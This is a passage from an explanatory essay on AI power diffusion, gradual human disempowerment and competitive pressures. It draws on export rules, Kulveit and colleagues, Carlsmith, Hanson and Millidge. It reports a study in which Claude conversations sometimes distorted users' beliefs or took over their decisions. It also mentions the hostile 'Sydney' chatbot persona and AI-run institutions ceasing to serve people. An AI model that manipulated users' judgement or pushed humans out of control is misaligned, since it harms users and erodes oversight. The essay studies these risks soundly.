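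### The American rule on remote access to chips

Governments can also deliberately work against diffusion. The United States already restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent computing power from data centres elsewhere. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around those restrictions, according to BIS (2026), the US export control agency.

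Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit for "significant" applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. The limit is the capacity of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, whereas OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

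The government argues that China could use this computing power for military purposes. A longer American lead might also reduce the pressure to race, if the United States used it to slow down. But the rule weakens one of the main forces keeping AI power divided. Because Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, users in other countries could fall further behind too. China would also have more reason to develop its own chips, which could eventually reduce American influence.

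The same rule removed an export control on AI model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model. The control was part of a January 2025 regulation that the government had stopped enforcing within months. American policy therefore restricts the means of building leading models more tightly than the spread of finished ones. BIS wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes, which would leave control with American companies and their government.

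### Forcing technology to spread

Buterin proposes strengthening diffusion on purpose. Governments could require companies to share technology or make it easier to copy, which he calls mandated diffusion. Mild versions already exist. The European Union requires new phones to use the same kind of charging port, and California refuses to enforce most contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor.

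Forethought suggests stronger measures for AI. A leading developer might have to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It might also have to sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Effective computing power accounts for better algorithms as well as more chips. If computing power for training grows fourfold a year, a tenfold gap is a lead of about 20 months, or less if algorithms also improve. Open-weight models are about four months behind the best models, so the rule would change little today. It would matter if one company began to widen its lead, for example by using AI to automate its research.

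Compulsory sharing gives companies less reason to pay for discoveries they must soon hand over, and sharing a model that can design weapons could give a single attacker enough help to cause a catastrophe. The effect on racing is uncertain. Losing hurts less when the winner has to share, which lowers e in the racing model, but sharing also brings the teams' capabilities closer together, which lowers μ. When teams know either everyone's capability or nobody's, the risk depends only on the ratio of μ to e, so a policy that halved both would leave the risk unchanged.

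A voluntary exchange may avoid some of these problems. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *IAEA Solution*, model a leader who shares some discoveries with a follower in return for a promise not to pursue a dangerous technology. The follower can start racing again if the leader stops sharing, so neither has to rely on trust alone. When the prize for winning is large, the bargain works only if the gap between them is neither too wide nor too narrow. US policy could therefore make such an agreement impossible by pushing China much further behind or by letting it draw level.

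Buterin's other remedy is adversarial interoperability, a term from the writer Cory Doctorow for making a product that works with an existing one without its maker's permission or help. An ad blocker does this to a website. For AI, a program could move a user's chat history and settings to a competing assistant, or let any assistant operate a service that a company had reserved for its own assistant. Users could then leave a dominant company without losing everything they had built up there.

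Legislators could support this cheaply by protecting people who make such tools from lawsuits. The protection would need exceptions for security, because a program that can read a user's conversations without the company's permission could also steal them. Companies would keep changing their systems to shut the tools out, and some would have legitimate reasons for doing so. Even where the tools worked, they would do more to spread customers among companies than to spread the ability to build leading AI. A new company that attracted millions of ChatGPT's users would still need billions of dollars' worth of chips, and would probably have to rent them from one of the five companies that own most of the world's supply.

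## How people could lose influence among many competing AIs

Even if measures like these kept any one company or AI from dominating the rest, people could still lose control of where the world is going. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without any AI trying to seize power. Companies, governments and individuals would hand over work and decisions to AI because it was better or cheaper. Eventually institutions would no longer need people, and so would have much less reason to respond to them.

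People can usually change the instructions for work they have handed over, or take the job back, so handing it over is not in itself a loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to regain it. They might still be numerous and prosperous, and even keep their formal authority.

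### Why institutions respond to people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, go on strike or boycott a company. Institutions also depend on people's work, spending, taxes and consent, which limits how badly they can treat people even when nobody is protesting. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate influence but is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen institutions without it.

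In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. About 60% of national output pays for labour, a share that has been fairly stable for more than a century. Cafés sell coffee because customers have money to buy it, and most customers have money because someone needs their work. If AI did that work, the money would by default go elsewhere, and businesses would have less reason to produce what people want.

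Earlier machines took over some tasks and left others to people. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to decide what to calculate. AI may become able to do both, along with most of the new jobs that displaced workers might otherwise have taken. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues use as an illustration, wages rise in the early years of automation and collapse before AI can do everything. Rising wages would therefore be weak evidence that workers' position was secure.

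People could lose influence to different degrees. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

Imagine a country that produces 100 units of income a year. Workers earn 60, owners of capital earn 40, and the government takes 30% of everything in tax. It is deciding whether to spend 3 units a year on schools that would raise workers' earnings by a quarter. Earnings would go up by 15 and tax revenue by 4.5, so the schools would more than pay for themselves. If t is the tax rate, g the proportional rise in earnings, L workers' total earnings and C the cost, the schools add to the government's budget when

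t × g × L > C.

With these numbers, workers have to earn more than 40 units in total.

Now suppose AI doubles the country's income to 200 while workers' earnings fall to 10. The government collects 60 units instead of 30, so it can afford the schools more easily, but they would still cost 3 units and bring in only 0.75 units of extra tax. Workers also lose most of their bargaining power, because taxes on their wages fall from 60% of the government's revenue to 5%, and the government could get by without that money.

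The government would no longer have a financial reason to pay for schools, though it might still do so because voters demand them or because its leaders care about children.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which get most of their money from sources such as oil and depend less on taxing their citizens. Such governments can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, needed educated workers, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that investing in them helped bring about democracy two generations later.

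*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a "token tax" on AI, makes the same comparison and urges governments to pass the tax while they still have a reason to look after citizens. It overstates the case by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Gulf governments have spent a lot of oil money on public jobs and services while giving citizens little say, which is closer to relative disempowerment. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. The comparison therefore suggests that a government can keep serving people it doesn't depend on, but that strong institutions help if they are already in place.

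States need people for more than taxes. Even a dictator relies on soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd or stand aside during a revolt. A government using automated weapons would not face such refusals, and AI surveillance could help it break up protests before they grew. Oil does not give rulers these advantages, so a state that relied on AI might need its citizens even less than a rentier state does.

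### How one loss leads to another

People might hope to use one institution to protect them from another, for example by voting to tax AI companies and share out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this shifts the burden onto the state. People who once earned wages would depend on the government for their income just as it was becoming less dependent on them. The token tax has the same weakness. It would help people who had lost their jobs, but it would also make the government depend on AI for revenue.

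Economic power can also weaken political control. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence legislation and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers could do the same, and their influence would grow as they replaced more workers.

Culture affects what people ask of companies and governments. Ideas have always depended on people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. This check on harmful beliefs would weaken if AIs wrote, recommended and increasingly consumed most of what was published.

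An early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it and journalists wrote about it, so descriptions of Sydney entered the text that developers use to train new models. Models from other companies can now imitate it after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm. It spread partly because AI models could easily reproduce it.

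### Why nobody can stop alone

A company that has people review every AI decision may be slower and more expensive than a competitor that doesn't. A country that keeps human officials and officers in charge may similarly worry about falling behind its rivals. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a military without AI would be outmatched, so a government could not remove AI from its own forces without endangering the country. People would also gradually lose the skills they needed to take over again.

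Suppose ten countries start with equally large economies. Nine keep people in charge and grow by 5% a year, while the tenth leaves nearly all decisions to AI and grows by 10%. The tenth country's share of total output rises from 10% to 31% after 30 years and 53% after 50. Most output would then come from an economy that people did not control, even though the other nine countries had never changed their policy.

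This result depends on human control slowing growth year after year. If human control instead made the nine countries 20% poorer without affecting their growth, the tenth country's share would rise only to about 12% and stay there. Keeping human judges and teachers might have this kind of fixed effect. Human control over research and investment is more likely to slow growth, so a cautious country would find it hardest to keep humans in control of those areas.

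Spreading power among more countries and companies makes this problem worse, because each additional competitor might refuse to hold back. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be much less effective unless most countries adopt them. Otherwise, the strongest economies could become those whose people have the least influence.

Critch and Krueger made an earlier version of this argument in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). Most technical safety research at the time dealt with one person giving instructions to one AI. Critch and Krueger argued that this situation would not last once the AI became powerful, because other people would want a share of control over it, its makers would want to sell copies, and rival laboratories would try to reproduce it. Soon many people would be giving instructions to many AIs, and the systems could interact in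 ways nobody had planned. They compared this to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms contributed to a sudden collapse in share prices.

A dangerous system could emerge without any one team building it. In one of their examples, one group releases an AI that is safe only because it lacks an important ability. Another group publishes an algorithm that supplies that ability, and the AI finds and uses it. Each group may have checked its own work carefully, but nobody was responsible for checking the combination.

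Critch and Krueger also imagined companies that run without any people. Some might mine metals or drill for oil and sell the materials to automated manufacturers. If such companies could get everything they needed from each other, people would have nothing to offer them in trade and so no economic influence over them. Machines can work in far more varied conditions than people, who need breathable air, clean water and food. An automated economy could destroy these as a side effect of its growth, which would threaten people's survival.

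Critch and Krueger did not claim that this would happen. Governments had successfully coordinated in the past, for example by agreeing in 1987 to ban chemicals that damage the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the danger. But that ban did not require countries to give up a technology that could do most of their work. Critch and Krueger advised preparing for a world of many people and many AIs before it arrived.

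### People as owners and rulers

A critic objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their wages without losing their income. If AIs own nothing, whatever they earn goes to the people who own them. Those owners could have AI invest for them, and their spending would still determine what the economy produced. Even if AIs did earn wages, governments could tax them heavily. The critic accepts that most people might lose power, but expects that power to pass to a small group of human owners and officials. The critic guesses that all people losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

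Many people own too little for ownership to protect them. Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that people with few savings when AI takes their jobs might have no way to support themselves. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that replacing human labour with AI would also entrench those who already hold power and reduce society's incentives to care about everyone else. One proposal is to give everyone a sum to invest and let them withdraw only the returns each year. Their income would then not depend on the government deciding each year to pay it.

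People who own a lot of capital may not be safe either. In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, Millidge gives the example of English landowners, who held a strong position at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. Commenting online on the critic's notes, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* added that it would be hard to spread investments across an economy changing so quickly. Property rights also depend on a state to enforce them, though the critic replied that people already rely on the state for this.

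They also disagreed about whether formal authority would mean anything. The co-author pointed out that Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, although he no longer decides how to spend it. Another reader replied that English kings had not lost their power peacefully. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave up powers partly because they had seen what could happen. On this reading, the monarchy's history looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual loss of influence.

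The critic doubts that a few dozen people at the top of the leading states and companies would compete until they lost control, since they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and would be few enough to make a deal. The co-author replied that the people nominally in charge of large institutions often serve the institution more than it serves them. A government's AI might serve the state as a whole, and officials would then approve decisions they had not made. Or it might serve the president personally, which would turn a republic into a dictatorship. The two outcomes might feel much the same to most citizens.

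This disagreement partly depends on how widely power is spread. When the critic tried to make the best case for gradual disempowerment, they imagined about 20 leading AI developers, several competing blocs of countries and hundreds of companies adapting AI for customers. Agreeing to stop was much harder with so many actors. The critic finds this scenario less likely because they think power will probably be more concentrated. Decentralisation might therefore reduce the danger of rule by a small group while making it more likely that nobody is in control.

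### A personal AI for everyone

Widely available AI might also give ordinary people more power. A personal AI could explain a new law, negotiate with an employer or warn its user about a harmful policy. In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one reader doubted that gradual disempowerment could happen if developers could cheaply align each AI with its user. The reader argued that people don't want to lose control, so they would ask their AIs how to prevent it and follow the advice.

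Another reader was less sure, because people also want comfort and don't like having their beliefs questioned. An AI could faithfully serve those wishes and leave its user worse off. Some evidence supports this worry. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for cases where the AI might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions. In some conversations, users asked for word-for-word scripts for romantic messages and apparently sent them unchanged.

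Even the most common kind of severe case, a serious risk of distorting the user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kinds of people giving ratings may have changed. Users also gave the moderate or severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average. Companies that compete for users' approval may therefore have a reason to offer AI that weakens their users' judgement, and adding more companies would not remove that reason.

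The study measured harm to individuals, which is far from showing that institutions have stopped responding to people. Sharma and colleagues suggest one way the two could be connected. People working with AI may outcompete people working alone, and if the AI's judgements gradually replaced those of the people using it, important work would reflect human values less, even if people still officially did it.

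Personal AIs would also face stronger opponents. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* points out that companies and states would have AIs too, and could pay for more computing power. A person suing a large company today faces other humans and sometimes outsmarts them. A cheap personal AI would have less chance against the best AI a company could buy. A company's AIs could also share information and work towards one goal, while millions of personal AIs would each serve someone with different wishes.

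To illustrate, the co-author supposes that individuals hold 60% of the power in society, and companies and states 20% each. If AI doubled what individuals could do but tripled what companies and states could do, individuals' share would fall to 50%, even though every person had become more capable. The co-author supports personal AIs but thinks people also need a state committed to strengthening its citizens. That would be hard to secure, because the state is one of the institutions that would be losing its reasons to serve them.

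### Resistance and competition for people

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out how people would react. They describe feedback that makes matters worse but little that would slow the process. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. The workers now at risk are often highly skilled and may be better at organising. Countries also differ a lot in their laws and institutions, so Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds and some trends to reverse.

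This is a fair criticism of any forecast that treats the outcome as inevitable. But a strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so resistance has the best chance while people are still hard to replace. Differences between countries help only if the more cautious ones can keep up, as the example of the ten economies shows. The critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* is less worried, arguing that a gradual problem leaves time to understand it and respond, with AI's help. Such a response depends on people recognising the problem while they still have enough influence to act.

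Competition can also protect people, since they can leave a bad company or country for a better one, but only while companies and countries want to attract them. In the schools example, a country would once have lost a valuable taxpayer when a worker left. After automation, the departure might save the country money, and it would have more reason to compete for data centres than for residents.

### Signs that it was happening

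Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of output that goes to labour and the share of major business decisions that AI makes. They would also measure how much popular culture people still create, how complex laws have become, and how much governments use AI in courts, policymaking and security. No single measure would be enough to show that people had lost influence. For example, labour's share could fall while people kept control as owners and voters, and an AI could make most decisions under rules that people could still change.

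Stronger evidence would come from cases where people tried to change course. One test is whether policies with clear majority support become less likely to pass as governments get more of their revenue from AI. Another is whether an agency or company can still overrule its AI systems, or run without them for a week, when it has a good reason to. If such attempts failed more often over time in several countries with different political systems, that would be hard to explain as ordinary delegation.

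Knowing where AI profits go would help to settle the dispute between Kulveit and colleagues and their critic. If a few people could spend the money however they liked, power would be concentrating in human hands. If most of it automatically went into expanding AI operations, and even the nominal owners could not redirect it without being driven out of business, those owners would be losing control too.

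## How competition can leave no one able to steer the future

Even if every AI does what its owner wants, and people keep enough property and votes to stay in charge, competition between their many companies and countries could still push the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls this an evolutionary future.

Assadi's historical example is the rise of farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers, so their societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases, so most people would probably have rejected the change, but they had no way to make that choice together.

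Deliberate choices seem to matter more today. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although Assadi thinks this probably makes them less competitive. The freedom to make such choices may be temporary. Technology now changes so fast that competition has little time to weed out slightly inefficient practices. If technology eventually stopped changing, the most competitive practices could spread and stay dominant indefinitely.

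AI could do all the work without human values losing their influence. Carlsmith compares this to a parent who hires a security guard to protect their children. The guard does the work, but its purpose comes from the parent's care for the children. The question is whether values like the parent's can keep their influence when agents with other values compete for the same resources.

### Colonists who cannot slow down

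An early formal version of the argument came from the search for alien civilisations. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) asked how colonists would behave after spreading from star to star for a very long time. In his model, each colony grows for a while and then launches probes to other stars. Whoever lands first keeps the star, because nobody can enforce a claim to a place they haven't reached. Colonies make their own decisions, and their values vary or can change.

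Let N be the number of probes a colony launches, and A the number it has to launch for one to survive the journey. At the front of the wave, where nearly every star is still free, each colony founds on average

G = N / A

new colonies. If N is 1,000 and A is 100, it founds ten. A group that left earlier, with only enough material for 200 probes, would still found two, and it would pull ahead of everyone else. Another group could then overtake it in the same way. This stops only when G falls to 1 and nobody can give up anything more for speed without dying out.

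Colonists at the front therefore put everything they can spare into moving faster. Any who stopped to enjoy a star would fall behind, and others would claim the stars ahead. This happens even if some colonists want a different way of life, because those colonists disappear from the frontier. Despite the paper's title, Hanson's model allows for large regions with plenty of unused resources, because the few colonists left behind would be hurrying to catch up.

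Selection needs many generations to produce this result. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make short trips and so go through many generations, whereas probes that crossed huge distances in one trip would go through only a few. If a trait made a group's descendants 1% more numerous in each generation, then after 1,000 generations they would be about 21,000 times as numerous as they would have been without it, but after three generations they would be only 3% more numerous. According to Hanson (2008), the outcome also depends on how strongly people's descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

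### Why Bostrom and Alexander looked to coordination

Bostrom applied similar reasoning to ordinary economic life in his 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution*. He imagined digital minds that could copy and redesign themselves. Minds that gave up play, humour and friendship might get more work done. Others might hand over one mental function after another to specialised programs, until the economy was still productive but nobody in it was conscious.

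Over a long enough time, even a small difference in growth rates would leave the slower-growing group with a tiny share of the wealth. If one group reinvested everything and grew by 5% a year, while an equally rich group spent some of its income on things it enjoyed and grew by 4.5%, the second group would have less than 1% of their combined wealth after 1,000 years.

A government with authority over both groups could tax the faster one until both grew at the same rate, but a country that did this alone would fall behind countries that didn't. Bostrom concluded that if competition favoured beings that people did not value, the only remedy might be coordinated control over the whole world, which would require a singleton.

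The blogger Scott Alexander collected many examples of harmful competition in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*. In one, a lake has 1,000 fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. But each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them makes a profit. If every farmer pays $300 a month for a filter, each makes $700. A farmer who then switches off the filter saves $300 and loses only $1. If they all do so, they earn nothing again.

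Alexander saw the same pattern in arms races, politics and the spread of farming. One competitor gains an advantage by sacrificing something people value, and the others have to do the same, until everyone has made the sacrifice and nobody is ahead. He thought that spare resources, physical limits and the need to please customers had kept this in check. For instance, an employer can't abolish sleep while the workers are human. But he expected technology to weaken these protections. Like Bostrom, he looked to a single dominant power to solve this, in his case a superintelligence that shared human values.

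### Races that an agreement can end

In a talk in San Francisco in July 2025, Carlsmith argued that this reasoning treats two problems with different solutions as one. All the fish farmers would rather earn $700 than nothing, so they have a reason to want an enforced agreement. Two countries in an arms race may also both prefer smaller armies and more money for other things. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such cases, because no one wants the wasteful outcome and better technology may make it easier to bargain and keep promises.

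Agreement is much harder with a rival that doesn't mind the waste. People who hope that good values can survive competition often rely on the strategy-stealing assumption, which Paul Christiano named after an argument in game theory. Under this assumption, actors with good values can copy whatever strategy their rivals use, and so suffer no lasting disadvantage. For example, someone who wants a happy universe could gather resources exactly as an AI that wants paperclips would, and use them differently only at the end.

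The interviewer in ForeCast's *Consciousness and Competition (with Joe Carlsmith)* gave the example of a community that wants to garden and a rival that only wants to build more factories. If the gardeners ignore the rival, it will eventually take over their land. They could instead build factories until they were secure and then go back to gardening, but this works only if competing doesn't destroy what they wanted to keep.

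### A rival that burns galaxies for speed

Carlsmith's main example is a value system that treats growth and resources as ends in themselves. He called such values "locust-like" in the talk but later regretted the name, so this section uses the more neutral "power-maximising". A power-maximising AI that reached a new galaxy might burn nearly all of it to reach the next galaxy 1% faster. Even an AI that wanted paperclips would consider that a waste, because it could have turned the galaxy into paperclips.

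A hypothetical example shows why the type of rival matters. Suppose two equally strong powers are racing for 1,000 galaxies. Burning 90% of each galaxy makes a power slightly faster, and the faster power reaches every new galaxy first. If they are equally fast, each gets 500. One power, the builder, wants to fill its galaxies with happy lives.

| The builder's rival | What happens | What the builder has left |
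|---|---|---|
| Wants paperclips | Both agree not to burn | 500 galaxies |
| Wants paperclips | They fail to agree and both burn | The equivalent of 50 |
| Maximises power | Both burn | The equivalent of 50 |
| Maximises power | Only the rival burns | None |

The builder and the paperclip maker would both gain from a deal that raised their share from 50 to 500. A rival that wants only to move as fast as possible would gain nothing from it. The builder can copy the rival's strategy, but it would lose nine-tenths of what it wins by doing so, while the rival gives up nothing it cares about.

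The two might still make a deal if the rival cared about how many galaxies it got to burn. The builder could let it have 900 and keep 100 intact, which would leave both better off than if they raced to burn them all. But the builder would be bargaining from a very weak position, as Carlsmith explained on ForeCast, and both sides would need some way to enforce the deal.

Competition could cause people with good values to lose control over most of the future, even if every AI obeyed its owner and everyone was willing to bargain. It could also create power-maximising values where none existed. An AI or company that began to value growth for its own sake might gain a slight advantage over others, and repeated selection could strengthen that preference.

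### How much a little extra speed would matter

Assadi credits Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, with first arguing that people who want happy lives could match such a rival. In 2012 Shulman pointed out that a probe needs an enormous amount of information to navigate and build things, so adding an instruction to create happy lives later would hardly make it heavier. He suggested that this might slow the probe by a trillionth. After a journey of 10 billion light-years, it would be only a hundredth of a light-year behind, which would matter far less than luck.

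A 1% difference in speed would matter much more. Over the same distance, the slower side would fall 100 million light-years behind, and neighbouring large galaxies are often only a few million light-years apart. Shulman's estimate is about how much a side loses by carrying good values, while Carlsmith's example is about how much it gains by burning resources. Both could be right, in which case the builder would have to burn resources too.

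Shulman's answer to that problem was to race at first and stop later. The expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race has an end, and nobody has a reason to burn the last galaxies they reach. These could be a large part of the total, because most of a sphere's volume is near its surface. If a power spread outwards evenly and burned everything in the inner 90% of the distance, 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of its galaxies would be left unburned. If it could stop burning them at 80%, about 49% would be left.

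In an online reply, Hanson agreed in principle but said this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that a probe could be programmed to be more patient than people. Digital copies can also use error-correcting codes, which would make accidental changes to a probe's goals much rarer than mutations in living things. But this plan assumes that the builder can hold on to its galaxies and somebody gives the probes good values before the race begins.

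### Other disadvantages of good values

Carlsmith lists several other ways in which good values could put their holders behind:

- They may rule out effective methods. A power that refuses to lie, cheat or steal could lose to one that will do all three.
- The most competitive strategy may itself cause harm. If the most efficient political system exploited its workers, copying it would defeat the purpose of winning.
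- Some people will want to protect biological humans, who are fragile and easy to threaten.
- Keeping values stable takes effort. A power that didn't care what its successors wanted could save that expense.
- Bad values may be easier to spread by persuasion.
- Careful actors take time to think. A power that never asked whether its methods caused suffering could move faster, even if it would have been horrified by the answer.

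A commenter on the talk added that the first probes might leave before cautious people had decided what they wanted to do with space.

Not every item favours bad values. A listener objected that Carlsmith could pick whichever rival would do best against good values. Carlsmith agreed that this was a little unfair and saw some hope in it, since real competition might never produce that rival. Strength also depends on circumstances, just as a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. Good values only need to beat the opponents that appear and gain enough power.

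Another listener asked why competition wouldn't reward goodness, as it does when companies compete to give customers what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve people in proportion to their wealth. A market of only AIs that wanted paperclips and staples could work perfectly and produce nothing that people valued.

Greater intelligence might not solve the problem either. On ForeCast, Carlsmith considered the possibility that moral truths exist and that any superintelligence would discover them. Even then, selection could favour minds that knew what was right but had little motivation to do it. Similarly, competition usually rewards correct mathematics because it helps with science, but if believing a false theorem made minds more powerful, enough selection might produce minds that believed it.

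Carlsmith is less certain that a world of power-maximisers would be worthless. They would have to be highly intelligent, build excellent spaceships and keep learning. If consciousness comes with any mind that understands itself well enough, they might have rich inner lives. Their world might be varied and always changing, perhaps with the mix of good and bad that people see in nature. Carlsmith thinks it could just as well be terrible, and considers this likely enough that nobody should let unlimited competition run just to find out.

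### Millidge's reply that competition creates values

Millidge doubts that fierce competition destroys what people care about, because he thinks competition created those things. Affection and friendship help animals get support when they are in trouble. Play and curiosity help them learn, while anger and envy make them punish cheats and resist anyone who grows too powerful. Human cultures turned these drives into ideas such as duty, honour and justice, which let large groups work together. Liberalism allows people who disagree to cooperate, and Millidge notes that liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

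*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) similarly treats morality as a set of evolved solutions to problems of cooperation. On this view, competing AIs might develop something like morality. The paper also argues that super-AIs could replace old societies because the AIs would be fitter, so cooperation may be more likely to survive than the people who started it.

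Millidge also expects competition to preserve variety. Every organism has limited energy, so it has to specialise. Each new species also creates opportunities for others, such as predators and parasites. Millidge thinks that a lack of competition mostly leads to random drift, which tends to make organisms less fit and to produce strange traits that people wouldn't value either.

These are good reasons to doubt that competition always ends in identical machines, but values that came from competition may not survive more of it. On ForeCast, Carlsmith imagined a small fish that creates a medium-sized fish, which then wonders whether to create a big one. The process has gone well so far for the medium fish, but the big fish would eat it. Carlsmith also doubts that the success of liberal societies shows much about the very long term, since that record covers only a couple of centuries and a few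 of the possible political systems.

The kindness that competition rewards may also be narrower than the kindness people value. Cooperation is most advantageous among agents of roughly equal power, as Millidge himself says, so competition gives the strong little reason to care for those who have nothing to offer.

Millidge also suggests a partial answer to this. If AIs could merge into larger minds, none would want to join one that cared only about paperclips, so the minds that grew would be those whose values appealed to many others. Power-maximisers could avoid the need to appeal to others if they could grow by copying themselves. Even a varied and cooperative world might have nobody able to steer it, just as none of the thousands of interdependent species in a rainforest decides what the forest will become.

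### Whether space favours defence

If a power needed few resources to defend whatever it reached first, it could stop competing once it had enough and live as it liked. Assadi gives the example of hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands, who kept their way of life while farmers took over the continents, because for a long time no farming society had ships that could reach them.

One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that space favours defence at about 80%. Distances are so great that an attacker would have to send far more resources than the defender would need. The commenter therefore expected unrestricted competition with power-maximisers to lose only about 20% of the future's value. These are personal guesses, and the commenter also gave reasons why space might favour attack. For example, the most efficient structures in space might be huge and unable to dodge, which would make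 them easy targets.

An attacker might also be able to destroy what it couldn't capture. The same commenter thought there was roughly a 40% chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which empty space collapses into a more stable state and destroys everything it reaches. If so, one reckless power could ruin the future for the others, even if they defended their borders well.

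Strong defence also makes it more valuable to reach unclaimed galaxies first, since the winner can keep them, and so it could give powers more reason to burn resources for speed. It can let many powers each choose their own path, but it can also leave them unable to correct one another. If a distant colony began to torture its inhabitants, nobody else could force it to stop, because its defences would also keep out rescuers.

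### Why steering has to happen early

On Earth, people can often agree on a rule after a problem appears and then make latecomers obey it. Distance could make this impossible in space. Suppose a group launches a probe at 99% of the speed of light, and the rest of humanity decides ten years later that it should turn back. A radio message travels only about 1% faster than the probe, so it would take 990 years to reach it. A ship travelling at 99.5% of the speed of light would take almost 2,000 years to catch up. Anyone trying to stop the probe would also have to know where it was going.

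In an online discussion in March 1998, Hanson explained why enforcing property rights would be hard in his model. Colonists would already be moving at the fastest speed they could sustain. Any rule that had an effect would slow those who followed it, so those who broke it would pull ahead. The resources needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. If each extra light-year doubled the resources needed, for instance, a lead of ten light-years would multiply them by 1,024. The programmer Wei Dai agreed that the enforcers would have to be other colonists in the same area, who would also need to stay loyal to the rule.

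Dai also suggested that the pressure to race might apply mainly at the borders between regions, leaving their interiors fairly peaceful. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said that someone would have to build a model to be sure. If Dai was right, people might keep a good deal of control within the interiors even after losing it at the borders.

Distance would be a problem for a singleton too. Millidge points out that a mind spread across several light-years would take years to complete a thought. A singleton expanding that far would have to send out separate successors and rely on them to keep its values. If their values changed, the singleton could become a collection of rivals without anyone planning it. To stay in control, it would need to make its successors trustworthy before they left, or keep them close to home.

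These examples are remote, but they show why waiting can be harmful. People may have to decide who can launch probes and what those probes can do before they know what they want from the future.

### Three ways to keep a choice

Assadi sees three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or a strong advantage for defence. If all three were missing, Assadi finds it hard to see how people could avoid one. This gives a minimum for the probability of an evolutionary future, assuming that humanity avoids extinction and a takeover by uncontrolled AI:

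P ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence).

The second probability assumes that no world government exists, and the third assumes that coordination has failed as well. With invented values of 70%, 60% and 50%, the minimum risk is 21%. For the minimum to fall below 1% with equal values, each condition would need at least about a 78% chance of appearing when the others had not. The true risk could be higher because a world government might fail to control competition or might break up. Even one that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time the earth may remain habitable.

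Coordination without a government sometimes works. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, agreed to limit the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered places. They drew lots for where to start and moved along by one place each day, so everyone had a turn at the best spots. The fishers monitored and enforced the system themselves. But they could see one another, and they all wanted there to be fish the following year.

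Powerful states find it harder to trust each other. Suppose two countries agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war, so they avoid fighting by letting it have 60% of the disputed territory. That territory may make it strong enough to demand the rest. Future rivals might jointly build AI systems to enforce a treaty, but each would worry that the other had secretly tampered with them. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write code for checking nuclear disarmament that looked honest to expert reviewers but secretly let a country cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead.

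Assadi also points out that the more competition determines history, the less any deliberate effort to control competition is likely to achieve.

### What limits on competition would risk

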